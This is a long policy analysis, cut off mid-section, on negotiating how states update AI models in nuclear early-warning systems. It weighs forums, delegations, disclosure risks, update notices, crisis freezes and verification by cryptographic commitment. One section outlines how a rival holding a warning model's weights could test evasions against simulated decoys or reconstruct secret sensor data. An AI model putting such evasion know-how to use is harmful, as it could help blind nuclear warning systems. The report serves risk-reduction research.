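In 2024, the United Nations General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a general resolution on military AI by 165 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. In 2025, it approved a resolution on the possible risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications by about 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Neither resolution is binding, and the United States and Russia, which have the most developed warning systems, both voted against the second.

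Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have done even less on the subject. They meet about every five years to review the treaty, and in May 2026 their conference ended without consensus for the third time in a row. Perry World House reports that the chair cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles and still could not get agreement, so the conference produced no agreed language on AI.

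None of these texts appears to mention how states update their models. The most useful wording is in the British, French and American promise of 2022, which covers actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Dozens of governments, but not China or Russia, endorsed the same phrase at a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul. A warning model informs such decisions, so a diplomat could argue that the promise covers how engineers update the model.

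### American, Chinese and Russian positions

The American government treats human control over nuclear weapons as settled policy, but it dislikes international rules on AI. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). His administration is more comfortable with two-country arrangements. Lonergan quotes Bessent as wanting the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency". American officials have long asked China to be more open about its nuclear forces, and they can point to their own published budgets and doctrine, though they do not disclose the details of warning software.

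China has a different view of transparency, in which a country with a smaller arsenal shows its good intentions through its policy and keeps the numbers and locations of its weapons secret to help them survive an attack. It has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and its foreign ministry stresses that China has called for their complete prohibition since it first acquired them. When Washington asked China to join three-way disarmament talks in February 2026, the ministry called the request "neither fair, reasonable, nor realistic" (ul Khaliq, 2026, *China rejects US demand to attend trilateral nuclear disarmament talks*).

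China has been more forthcoming about human control. Its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in June that military AI could increase the risk of miscalculation and that weapons should remain under human control, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). China also objects to using AI safety as a pretext for technological barriers. Beijing is therefore more likely to accept a proposal on model updates that does not ask about the size of its arsenal or involve limits on chips.

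Russia also says that humans must control nuclear weapons. But it has resisted discussing any one nuclear risk separately from the wider balance of forces, especially American missile defence. In May 2026 Putin and Xi declared that Trump's planned missile shield threatened strategic stability and criticised Washington for letting New START lapse, according to Gulf Today's *Xi and Putin condemn America's irresponsible n-policy at summit* (2026). Trump had not responded to a Russian proposal to keep the treaty's limits for another year. Officials in Moscow may therefore suspect that American questions about their warning software are meant to find out how to blind it.

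### India and Pakistan

For India and Pakistan, the main difficulty is time. Islamabad and New Delhi are about 690 kilometres apart. On a simple trajectory that leaves the ground at 45 degrees, ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile with range R flies for

t = √(2R ÷ g) = √(2 × 690,000 ÷ 9.8) ≈ 375 seconds,

or a little over six minutes. Its engines need perhaps another minute to get it up to speed. A two-minute human check would take up about 7 percent of the half-hour flight between Russia and the United States, but nearly 30 percent of this one.

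Neither country is known to operate infrared warning satellites, so both would probably have to rely on radar and could not confirm an attack with a second type of sensor, as dual phenomenology requires. This makes a faulty update to the radar software more serious. But seven minutes may be too short for either government to plan on launching before the first warhead lands. The greater danger is probably that a false warning leads one side to move its missiles or prepare its warheads, and the other side sees this.

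India has a policy of no first use, with some exceptions, and refuses to join the NPT because it considers the treaty discriminatory. It also has to think about China, so it will not treat its nuclear forces as an issue between itself and Pakistan alone. Pakistan keeps the option of using nuclear weapons first because India has larger conventional forces, and it prefers agreements that restrain both nuclear and conventional forces. Each country would worry that what it discloses might reach others. Pakistan and China are close military partners, so Indian officials would have to assume that anything they told Islamabad could reach Beijing.

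A 2007 agreement requires India and Pakistan to notify each other of accidents with nuclear weapons, and their military operations chiefs used a hotline to arrange the ceasefire that ended the fighting of May 2025. But their experts do not appear to have held talks on nuclear confidence-building since 2012, so a few rules implemented through the existing military hotline are more realistic than a new dialogue.

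### Comparing the forums

Officials could discuss model updates in an existing forum or in one that leaders have recently promised. The table gives a rough judgement of each option.

| Forum | Who is absent | Would people from warning systems attend? | Secrecy | In a crisis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US–China AI Dialogue | Russia and all other nuclear states | Unlikely while economic officials lead | Closed | Exposed to disputes over trade and Taiwan |
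| US–China military talks | The same | Possible | Closed | China has broken off such talks before |
| US–Russia | China | Yes, there is a precedent | Closed | Message channel is durable, talks are not |
| US–China–Russia | The other six | Not yet known | Probably closed | Untested |
| Five NPT nuclear-weapon states | India, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea | Mostly diplomats and policy officials | Closed | Has met in wartime, but slowly |
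| All nine | Nobody | Only in a new technical group | Hard to keep | Poor |
| REAIM summits | Russia, North Korea | A few officers at most | Largely public | Not designed for it |
| CEND working groups | North Korea, at least | Mostly diplomats | Off the record | Not designed for it |
| Expert talks | Serving officials, in most cases | Retired ones can | Private | May continue when official talks stop |

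In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea began REAIM, a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain. Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament (CEND) is an American initiative whose working groups have brought together several dozen countries with and without nuclear weapons.

Closed talks can keep a warning centre's procedures from the press and from other countries, but not from the rivals taking part. In larger meetings, each state can disclose only what it is willing to tell the participant it trusts least. Talks between two states involve one relationship, while talks among five involve ten and talks among nine involve 36. American officials might tell Russia something about how they test a radar model but refuse to say it in front of North Korea. A forum of all nine nuclear-armed states could therefore agree on a general principle, but probably not on how to carry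 it out.

The hardest choice is whether the United States should start with Russia or China. Talks with Russia would probably reduce the danger more. Both countries have large warning networks and keep the option of launching before an attack lands, and their officers have monitored launch data together in Colorado. But Washington suspended strategic stability talks with Moscow when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and new talks could end as abruptly. China's warning system is less mature, so the two sides might agree on good practices before bad ones become established. The American and Chinese leaders also keep meeting and have put AI on their agenda.

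However, the United States and China have a poor record of talking in a crisis. China suspended arms control consultations with the United States in July 2024 in protest at arms sales to Taiwan. As AsiaOne reports, Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that Chinese officials would not take American calls during the spy balloon incident of February 2023. She says nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to Washington until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". A promise about updates should therefore work without a telephone call, with each side knowing beforehand what it will do when tension rises.

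The three-way dialogue would remove the need to choose between the two partners. China had rejected three-way disarmament talks nine months earlier, but a dialogue on nuclear risks does not require it to discuss limits on its arsenal. Model updates would suit such an agenda well because China could discuss them without discussing those limits. But the dialogue might never start, or each government might spend it complaining about missile defence and the others' new weapons.

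The five NPT nuclear-weapon states have a slower but steadier process. In a White House *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022), they called avoiding war among themselves one of their foremost responsibilities. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, yet officials from all five met in Geneva in July 2024. Documents collected in *P5 Conferences* (2026) also record a "candid discussion" of nuclear doctrines, chaired by China. The five published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2015, and adding definitions of "model update" and "human control" to it would be useful even if they never agreed on anything else.

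REAIM and CEND are better places to spread an idea than to work out its details. At the REAIM summit in Spain in February 2026, the United States and China declined to sign the final declaration. But such meetings give a say to countries without nuclear weapons, which would also suffer in a nuclear war. A government could use one to publish its own rules for updating warning models and invite others to do the same. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva includes all nine nuclear-armed states, but it works by consensus and has not negotiated a treaty since the 1990s.

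### Starting with experts

Diplomats call talks between officials Track 1, talks between outside experts Track 2, and meetings that mix the two groups Track 1.5. The most relevant expert group on AI is probably the one that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have convened since 2019. Two of its participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published proposals in September 2026, two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington.

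Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. Jiang proposes a ban on autonomous attacks against those systems, a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control". He worries that the two governments could use identical language to justify different amounts of autonomy. AsiaOne found that neither government had publicly endorsed the reported proposals, none of which concerns routine updates. But the experts' work informs official discussions, and the governments' 2024 promise on human control shows that they can agree on at least one of the principles involved.

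An expert group could discuss updates using an invented model, such as one that screens sunlit clouds, instead of a real warning system. Its members could work out which changes each country's engineers would want to know about. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting AI cooperation with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal no sensitive details. Perry World House says testing practices for commercial AI are already partly public, so governments could refer to them in an agreement without exposing secret programmes.

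Perry World House also argues that armed forces adopt AI slowly enough for an agreement to stay relevant for years. This is a fair answer to people who think technology will outpace any agreement, but it applies better to adopting new systems than to updating existing ones. The supplier of the new American missile-warning software promised four major deliveries in 24 months. Most diplomats could not negotiate a list of permitted changes that quickly. An agreement would therefore have to cover the procedure for making changes rather than the models themselves.

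Participants in expert talks cannot commit their governments to anything, and retired officers may describe a warning centre as it was ten years ago. Officials should therefore attend some sessions as observers, and each government should assign someone to read the results and reply. If neither government has replied after a year, the talks are probably not influencing either one.

### Who should be in the delegation

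A delegation on this subject needs a mix of people who rarely serve on the same delegation. Eight might be enough, for example two warning officers, two test engineers, two diplomats, a lawyer and an official who decides what intelligence information the others may disclose.

The warning officers know what happens on a shift when a new version behaves strangely. Without them, the delegation may agree to a rule that nobody could follow in the few minutes available. The test engineers know which changes are routine and which are risky, and they would notice a loophole, such as the text failing to cover alarm thresholds. These engineers should come from the office that tests the system, because the developers and their contractors have a commercial interest in frequent releases. Contractors may know the software best, but they can answer the delegation's questions from home.

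The disclosure official is easy to leave out and probably the hardest to replace. Suppose a Chinese engineer asks how long the Americans run a new version on live data before they release it. An American engineer replies that the trial needs 3 million harmless events and takes 18 months. Neither figure is necessarily alarming on its own, but together they let the Chinese delegation work out that American satellites record about 2 million such events a year, which is a clue to how sensitive the satellites are. An official who can approve or refuse such answers during a coffee break will keep the talks moving, while one who has to send every question to the capital may delay them for months.

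Diplomats should lead, because they know what earlier agreements covered and can tell a refusal from a request for more time. They also have to secure agreement from the right institutions at home, and Washington would have to consult Ottawa before discussing NORAD's procedures. In China, the foreign ministry's arms control department has formal responsibility for AI, according to AsiaOne, but the armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. Washington divides responsibility for AI among the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. Each side could easily send people who lack authority over the other's main concern.

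### The limits of a dialogue led by finance officials

The current US–China dialogue has this problem. Treasury Secretary Bessent has led the American side, and his Chinese counterpart in the talks before the September summit was He Lifeng, the vice premier responsible for the economy. China's commerce ministry says the first AI session took place within the two countries' economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

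Finance officials do not command warning centres, and military officers have little reason to bring sensitive questions to a trade meeting. A trade meeting also invites bargaining. The trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027, and they still disagree over chips, farm goods and rare earths. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, says in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) that China has learned to fulfil its promises step by step. A safety measure for nuclear warning should not depend on how many soybeans China buys, even if a step-by-step approach may be sensible for the purchases themselves.

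The finance channel still has advantages. It has met, and both of its leaders have access to their presidents, which matters a great deal in a system where junior officials will not act alone. Bessent also announced the understanding on military AI in November, so his role already extends beyond economics. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level and military contacts in September suggested an effort to make stability more durable, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

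The finance officials could therefore start the talks and leave the technical work to others. At their next meeting, expected at the G20 summit in Miami in December, Trump and Xi could ask their defence ministries to form a small technical group on warning software. It could work under the planned military memorandum on crisis communication, so that a quarrel over tariffs would not automatically end it. The list of participants would be an early test, because the group is unlikely to get far without someone who has worked in a warning centre or tested its software.

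## What to propose, and what each proposal would reveal

A delegation first has to decide whether to ask states to use less AI in nuclear warning systems or to update it more carefully. A state that wants no trained models in these systems has little reason to negotiate a form for reporting updates.

### Restricting AI or regulating how it changes

The best-known call for restriction came from the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, where laureates and other experts met at the Vatican in July 2026. *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), better known as the Rome Declaration, calls for a treaty banning the "reckless integration" of AI into the systems that control and launch nuclear weapons. It does not define "reckless", and it leaves open whether these systems include missile warning. A government could therefore sign such a treaty, keep its warning models and argue that it uses them carefully.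 The European Leadership Network, a think tank in London, has published a more specific idea, a moratorium on high-risk models, but states would still have to agree on which models those are.

The argument for keeping models out of warning systems is that testing can't establish how safe they are. No state can collect data on enough real launches to show that a new version rarely misses one, and none has data from a nuclear attack. Careful updating can therefore reduce the risk but not eliminate it, and nobody knows how large it is. A state that doesn't use a model avoids updates altogether. Shanahan wrote in 2025 that there may be no better case for the precautionary principle, under which people who want to introduce a risky technology must first show that it is safe.

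This argument still applies when humans control launches. Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, said that the most consequential risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true". A warning model shapes those beliefs even if it has no control over weapons.

People who favour limited use reply that warning systems without AI also make mistakes. In a study of AI and other commercial technologies, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (2025) listed "improved warning confidence" among the opportunities. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* extends the argument to the president's decision, suggesting that a leader with only a few minutes might compare the options more carefully with an AI tool.

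A state can also benefit from a rival's AI model. Acton, McDonald and Vaddi, three arms control specialists, warn that China's new early-warning system might mistake an American missile test for an attack. If a trained model helped Chinese officers tell a test from an attack, its use would make Americans safer.

Lin (2025) takes a middle position in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. His five principles include meaningful human control, awareness of how hard international agreements are to verify, and judging the risks of AI within a country's whole nuclear posture. The last principle implies that the same model is much more dangerous in a country that might launch on warning than in one that would wait for the first explosion.

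A ban would also be hard to carry out. The developer of the new American missile-warning software says it contains AI throughout, so the United States would first have to remove components already in service. Removing them would itself be a major update, and other countries could not see whether it had happened.

Some supporters of disarmament may object that rules for updating would legitimise AI in nuclear systems. The Rome Declaration urges the world to reject the "normalization of nuclear weapons as permanent instruments of security", and an agreed form for reporting model updates could look like an example of this. Governments might also present the form as an achievement and feel less pressure to do anything harder.

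Nikita Gryazin answers a broader version of this objection in the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026). He thinks practical risk reduction can lower the danger now, while disarmament talks remain blocked, and that confidence-building measures could establish practices for a later treaty to build on. This is plausible, but interim measures can last for decades without leading to a treaty. Negotiators could reduce the problem by stating in the text that it does not endorse any use of AI in nuclear systems. The Rome Declaration calls on nuclear states to review their existing safeguards, so its supporters do not reject all work on systems already in service.

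Rules for updating are a sensible place to start, because some models are apparently in service and a ban would take years to negotiate. States could also agree to a few narrow prohibitions, such as not using a model that keeps learning in live service, or a single model that processes both the infrared and the radar data.

### Why reassurance can help an attacker

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though most agreements would save both sides money. In their theory, one state could secretly arm and another tries to detect it. A deal has to be transparent enough for the watching state to detect cheating, but also secure enough that monitoring doesn't teach it so much that it would rather attack than keep the deal.

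Without the discount that Coe and Vaynman apply to future gains, cheating does not pay if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt succeeds, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not succeeded. G is the gain from success, k is the cost of trying, and S is the most the cheater could lose when the deal collapses.

Suppose λ is 0.5, G is 100, S is 60 and k is 5, in invented units. The right side is then 45 and the left side is 30 + 30τ, so the rival must detect at least half of the attempts. If it could detect up to 70 percent before it learned enough to make an attack attractive, the two states could agree on any level of monitoring between 50 and 70 percent. If that limit were 40 percent, no deal would work.

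Coe and Vaynman find that a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, unless transparency conflicts with security in this way. When it does, even a state with nothing to hide may refuse inspections. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War because it believed that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. So a government's refusal to show its warning model is only weak evidence that it updates the model carelessly.

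The conflict is worst when what inspectors need to check is kept alongside other secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material, which inspectors could check at a few large plants, with a ban on turning the material into weapons, whose verification might require access to many military bases. Warning models are an extreme case because the model itself is secret.

But the theory also gives some reason for optimism. A state that secretly skips a test on its own warning model gains little except time and puts itself in danger. If G falls from 100 to 10 in the example, the right side becomes zero and the deal holds without any monitoring. Promises to update carefully may therefore need less checking than limits on weapons. A state gains more, however, by breaking a promise that prevents it from repairing a weakness during a crisis.

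### What a model can give away

No proposal should ask for a model's weights, because they would reveal the most. A rival with a copy could test the model on its own computers against millions of simulated launches and decoys, and keep the ones the model got wrong. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) lists model evasion among the dangers of adding AI to NC3, along with model inversion, in which an attacker uses a model to reconstruct information about its training data. For a warning model, that could include recordings from secret sensors.

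A rival would learn almost nothing from an alarm threshold of 0.9 without the model that produces the score. If the same threshold were given in physical terms, such as how bright a plume must be, missile designers would learn how much they have to dim it. Lowering the threshold may also reveal that the country fears it is missing launches or expects an attack.

The archive of test cases can reveal gaps in a country's sensors because a rival can check it against its own launches. If the rival fired 12 test missiles in a year and finds only nine in the archive, the sensors may have missed the other three. Engineers may instead have set those cases aside for another test, but the rival still learns which flight paths to investigate.

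Even the date of an update can expose a missed launch. As an invented example, suppose that a rival tests a new missile and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the other side's model missed it. After a miss, the other side has a 90 percent chance of updating within two weeks. Otherwise, it has only a 15 percent chance of doing so, because it updates about four times a year at unrelated times. If the rival then receives notice of an update, it should raise its estimate of a miss to

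(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 60 percent.

If the rival expects a prompt notice after every update and none arrives within two weeks, the estimate should fall to about 3 percent.

A date can also show when a system is weak. For the first few days after an update, officers are still getting used to the new version, and the infrared and radar channels may be running versions that have never worked together.

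By contrast, a rival learns little of military value from hearing that an independent office approves updates or that engineers can return to an earlier version. Answers that are harmless on their own can still reveal something sensitive when combined, and Coe and Vaynman note that voluntary reports may allow unintended inferences. The official who clears disclosures should therefore keep a list of everything the delegation has revealed and check each new answer against it.

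Participants in the exercise run by Wehsener and colleagues had a different worry about testing, that a state that shared too much about its procedures would help an adversary improve its systems. But they also recognised that more reliable nuclear systems lower the risk of war. For warning models, a state should usually want its rival's tests to improve, as long as the details it shares do not reveal how to evade the state's own sensors.

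### Earlier lists of measures

Wehsener and colleagues produced the most systematic list of confidence-building measures for AI in NC3. They worked for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in California, and the US State Department sponsored the project. The list grew out of workshops and a tabletop exercise with officials and AI researchers. Twelve scales in four groups run from measures that need little effort and international collaboration to measures that need a lot. These are some of the examples at each end:

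| Subject | Least effort | Most effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on AI | An official rules out an AI "dead hand", which could launch weapons automatically | Nuclear states sign a multilateral agreement |
| Safety tests | An official promises internal standards for nuclear systems | Several countries agree on standards and accept inspections |
| Communication | An ambassador sends a counterpart a WhatsApp message about an AI incident | The American, Russian and Chinese presidents share a hotline |
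| Education | A department briefs its own staff | Officials and researchers from several countries meet regularly |

The scales do not show how effective each measure would be or how much it would reveal. A hotline ranks above a public statement because it takes more work, so the ranking is not evidence that a hotline prevents more accidents. None of the listed measures is a notice of a model update or a freeze on updates, though several could lead to one.

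A newer project is supposed to produce more specific proposals. According to its *Firebreaks* page, the European Leadership Network is working with the Arms Control Association in Washington and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, with money from the Carnegie Corporation of New York. The partners promise a "comprehensive menu of specific options" for reducing the risks of AI in nuclear operations. They plan to test the options for the United States in tabletop exercises, then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the proposals would work there.

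As of early December 2026, the partners do not seem to have published the menu. The Arms Control Association has published related work in its magazine, including *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026), which calls for agreements to turn human control from a broad principle into operational safeguards. Another November article has almost the same title as the project and may be part of it.

The association's director, Kimball (2026), makes the most concrete suggestions so far in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*. He wants nuclear-armed states to hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. He also wants military officials to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, and independent auditors to check their practices. A firebreak could stop a program from sending an order, but it would not stop a false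 launch report from convincing a president. Regular reports and audits would be more useful for warning models, if the auditors had security clearances and the public version left out details that expose a sensor.

### Measures that reveal little

Proposals on model updates can be arranged as a series of steps, from an agreed vocabulary to a mutual freeze on updates during a crisis. This series is hypothetical, and no government appears to have proposed it. States could stop at any step, and the early ones would still be useful.

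A shared vocabulary comes first because later promises depend on it. Su and colleagues found that states lack a common understanding of terms such as "human-in-the-loop" and "meaningful human control", and that this holds back common standards. Russia has objected to "explainability" in international agreements because international law does not clearly define it, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Plainer terms such as "model update" and "return to an earlier version" may be easier to agree on.

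Definitions reveal almost nothing, although a delegation that fights to exclude alarm thresholds may suggest that its country changes them often. A state could abuse the talks by insisting on a narrow definition, such as one that covers only retraining, or by arguing about words for years to avoid making any promise. To test the definitions, each delegation could separately sort 20 invented changes into major updates, minor updates and changes that do not count. If the delegations disagree on more than two or three, the definitions need more work.

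**A public statement of principles** could commit a government to having someone outside the development team approve every major update, testing the new version against the old one case by case, and keeping a previous version ready for use. It would show the rival which practices the government has accepted but little else, because it would contain no numbers, dates or names of systems. Careful officials could also cite it when a commander wants to skip a test.

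Such statements are easy to make, and governments can avoid applying them by relabeling a system. Some players in the 2023 exercise proposed telling the adversary that their AI systems were still in research and development. A government could likewise describe a model that officers rely on every day as a trial. In War on the Rocks, Scharre and Depp call the American and Chinese commitment to human control a valuable first step, with much work left to do. A statement on updates would be a similar step. It would succeed if governments wrote its principles into binding domestic rules within a year or two, rather than only mentioning them at conferences.

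The next step is to exchange written update policies. Each side would explain who approves an update, what kinds of tests it must pass, how engineers reverse it and how these rules change in a crisis. Each side's engineers could then see whether the rival had overlooked a known danger, such as installing the same new component in both sensor channels on the same day. They might also find a good idea to copy.

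The policies would reveal how the bureaucracy works, which could help a spy choose whom to recruit. They should leave out the length of trials and the number of test cases, because these can show how many events a sensor records. A state might write an impressive policy for foreigners and follow a different one at home. The United States might also hand over its published manuals and get a page of slogans back. To prevent this, the two sides can agree on an outline in advance and exchange the documents at the same time. The best sign of success would be a change in one side's real policy after a question from the other. If neither side asks a specific question, the exchange has probably become a formality.

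**A tabletop exercise** would test the policies on an invented system. In one scenario, a country with two satellites and one radar installs a new model on Monday. A border clash begins on Wednesday, and on Thursday night the model reports three launches that the radar cannot confirm. Mixed teams would decide whether to keep the new version and what to tell the neighbouring country. The organisers could then change one fact, such as the date of the update, and run the scenario again.

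The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* describes a workshop on four hypothetical worlds, each with different amounts of AI, governance and human oversight. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* urges governments to fund more wargames because they show how people behave under pressure.

In the 2023 exercise, players worried a great deal about corrupted data and unreliable models, and they trusted human sources more than machines. Yet some wanted to keep the AI systems running in a crisis to measure their accuracy. Others would test the systems during a crisis but not use them. Officers from two countries could easily disagree about this, and it would be better for them to find out in an exercise than in a real crisis.

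The main danger of an exercise is that players reveal real procedures out of habit. An officer who always waits for a particular radar in the game probably does so at work. A government might also send intelligence officers to study how the other side makes decisions, or tell its players to act more cautiously than they would in reality. Having players switch countries halfway through would make both abuses somewhat harder. Exercises are also much simpler than a real crisis, and Shanahan calls them "crucial, yet insufficient". An exercise is worthwhile if it leads to a specific change, such as a new definition or an extra line in a notice.

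### Notices about incidents and updates

An incident notice would tell the rival that a warning system had produced a false report or that someone had tampered with the system. Gryazin suggests dedicated communication procedures for AI incidents as an early voluntary step. The notice matters most when the false report has caused a visible reaction, such as bomber crews starting their engines, because the rival might otherwise mistake the reaction for preparation for an attack.

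The message should therefore describe the forces and give few details about the software. For example, it could state that a false warning occurred at 02:26, that no attack was under way, and that the crews were returning to normal duty. The rival would learn that the system had failed, but not which sensor was responsible or what had caused its error.

A state preparing to attack could misuse the notice by blaming its bombers' activity on a computer fault. The recipient should check whether the forces return to normal. A state could also send so many trivial notices that nobody reads them, so the two sides need a threshold for sending one, such as a false report that changes the readiness of nuclear forces. They can test the procedure in drills by measuring how long a notice takes to reach the officers in the other country's warning centre. In 1995, Norway's notice of a research rocket never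 reached Russia's radar operators.

Notices sent after major updates would reveal more because they would also cover changes that caused no trouble. The following example of such a notice uses invented entries.

| Field | Sample entry | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period | 1 January to 30 June 2027 | Makes the notice routine and hides exact dates |
| Major updates in the period | At least one | Shows that the system changed |
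| Kind of change | Retraining | Uses the agreed vocabulary |
| Function | Detection or tracking | Covers satellites and radars alike |
| Approved outside the development team | Yes | Shows that developers did not approve their own work |
| Compared with the old version case by case | Yes | Shows that engineers looked for new errors |
| Trial on live data without alarms | Completed | Shows that the new version met real conditions first |
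| Officers trained before release | Yes | Reduces surprise on the first shifts |
| Earlier version ready for use | Yes | Shows that engineers can reverse the change |
| Exceptions to the normal procedure | None | Makes shortcuts harder to hide |
| Contact | Duty officer, risk reduction centre | Allows questions and corrections |

The form leaves out the sensor, the site and the supplier because each would help a spy or saboteur choose a target. It also leaves out error rates, alarm thresholds and the types of missile in the tests because these could show the rival how to avoid detection. It has no space for the reason behind an update because an honest answer would often reveal that the old version missed something.

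Even a version number can reveal too much. If a state listed version 14 in one notice and version 22 in the next, its rival would learn that there had been seven versions in between.

The line on exceptions is the hardest for a state to fill in honestly. Reporting even one exception admits that engineers took a shortcut and may suggest that they were repairing something urgent. But without this line, a state could rush every update and still return a perfect form. The form should require only the number of exceptions, and each side should expect an occasional one, because a state that reports none for ten years is either very disciplined or not reporting them.

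The obvious way to abuse the notices is to lie, since most entries are a simple yes. A government could also split a major update into several minor ones to avoid reporting it. The notices are more likely to work if they lead to questions and corrections, and if both sides keep sending them when relations are bad.

### Advance notice, delayed notice or yearly totals

The sample form reports updates after they have happened, but states could also announce them in advance or publish only the number each year.

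Advance notice would give the rival the most practical help. The rival could postpone a missile test until the other side's officers knew their new version, and it could prepare its own analysts for unusual reactions. Gryazin cites the Vienna Document, a European agreement from the end of the Cold War under which states announce major military activities beforehand. But troop movements are visible anyway, so announcing them reveals less than announcing a hidden change to a warning system. An attacker could also use advance notice to choose when to strike or when to try to deceive the system.

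Delayed notice greatly reduces the leak. In the earlier example, a prompt notice raised the estimated chance of a missed launch from 20 to 60 percent. A half-yearly form that reports "at least one" major update would raise it only to about 22 percent, because a country that updates four times a year nearly always has something to report. The form should go out on a fixed date even when there were no updates, since a missing form would also be a clue. But a notice sent in July comes too late to help other countries understand why a warning centre behaved strangely in March.

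Yearly totals are the safest to share, but the rival learns little from them. If a country reports four major updates in one year and 12 in the next, it may be repairing a serious fault, introducing new satellites or releasing smaller updates. The jump might worry the rival more than reassure it. Totals are also easy to manipulate, because a government can combine three updates into one.

Half-yearly notices would probably suit an agreement between rivals best, with the incident channel for anything urgent. Yearly totals would suit a public report or a larger group that includes states with little trust in one another. Advance notice makes sense mainly between allies, who may rely on the same warning data and need to prepare for the change.

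### A mutual crisis freeze

The most ambitious proposal is for two rivals to promise each other that they won't update their AI models during a crisis. Each could adopt the rule alone, but a mutual pledge could make it harder to break. A commander who wanted to install a half-tested version would need to persuade a leader to violate an international commitment. The pledge would also rule out using a crisis to measure how well an AI system works, an idea some players had in the 2023 exercise.

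A freeze does not affect both sides equally. Suppose A's model misses 1 percent of B's missiles, while B's model misses 10 percent of A's. B has tested an update that would cut this to 4 percent, but the freeze begins the day before release. A loses nothing, while B must go through the crisis missing two and a half times as many launches as it would with the update. B may break the pledge or, worse, put its missiles on higher alert because it does not trust its warning system.

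Letting each side finish an update that has already passed all its tests would make the pledge fairer, but a state could keep several tested versions in reserve and use the exception repeatedly. A limit of one release within the first two days would reduce this abuse, though officers would still have to learn a new version in a crisis.

Either side could also exploit the start of the freeze. If A can trigger it, A might install its own update and then declare a crisis while B is still testing. A formal declaration also shows the rival that a government considers the situation dangerous. The rival may not have thought so, and might raise its own alert in response.

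Ending the freeze is even more delicate. A government may announce in the third week of a crisis that it is about to update its warning software only because its engineers want to repair an ageing filter, but the other side could see the update as the last preparation before a war. Automatic expiry after 14 days avoids the announcement, but if the two sides have to agree to renew the freeze, a refusal will send the same signal.

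Neither side could see whether the other was keeping the pledge. Coe and Vaynman contrast the Cold War talks on a freeze with SALT I, the first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. A deal became possible in SALT I because the superpowers had become better at monitoring each other without inspections. No similar improvement in monitoring software updates is in sight. Their theory also assumes that a state never mistakenly detects cheating. In a real crisis, a broken sensor could change how the rival's warning centre behaves, which might look like a secret update.

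The most practical version is probably for both governments to make parallel promises in peacetime. Each would announce that its rules include a crisis freeze, explain in general terms what triggers it, and promise not to announce when one begins or ends. Each would report only the number of emergency repairs, in its next half-yearly notice, so that its rival would not learn about a security hole in time to exploit it. This gives up the chance to calm the other side by announcing a freeze, but it also avoids alarming them by announcing its end.

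Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the pledge had worked. The best evidence would come after a crisis, if both governments reported few or no exceptions and could explain, at least in private, why each one could not wait. Proving those reports true would require methods that the pledge does not provide.

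## How promises about updates could be checked without exposing the system

After a crisis, a government may report that it made no emergency repairs to its warning models. Its rival cannot directly check this. The government could offer evidence, but how convincing that evidence is depends on exactly what it is meant to prove.

In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) ask how broad goals for governing AI could become concrete claims that someone can check. The group includes Chinese and Western researchers, so there is at least some collaboration on the problem, but their work covers the most capable AI models in general rather than missile warning.

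For updates to warning models, negotiators should keep four claims apart:

- The state has a procedure for updating its models.
- A particular update passed its tests.
- Nobody updated the model during a particular period.
- The model that the state declared is the one in service.

Any of the four claims can be true while the others are false. An air force might follow a good procedure all year but skip it one night during a crisis, or it might test one version and install another. No government seems to have built a tool for checking any of them in a warning system, so negotiators would have to borrow methods from cryptography, commercial AI and the inspection of missiles and warheads.

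### Fixing a model without showing it

A cryptographic commitment is a short code that fixes the content of a secret file, so the owner cannot later swap the file unnoticed. A hash function, which is a public formula that turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length, produces the code. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single weight in a model changes about half of those bits.

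Suppose that country A wants to fix a model before an audit by country B:

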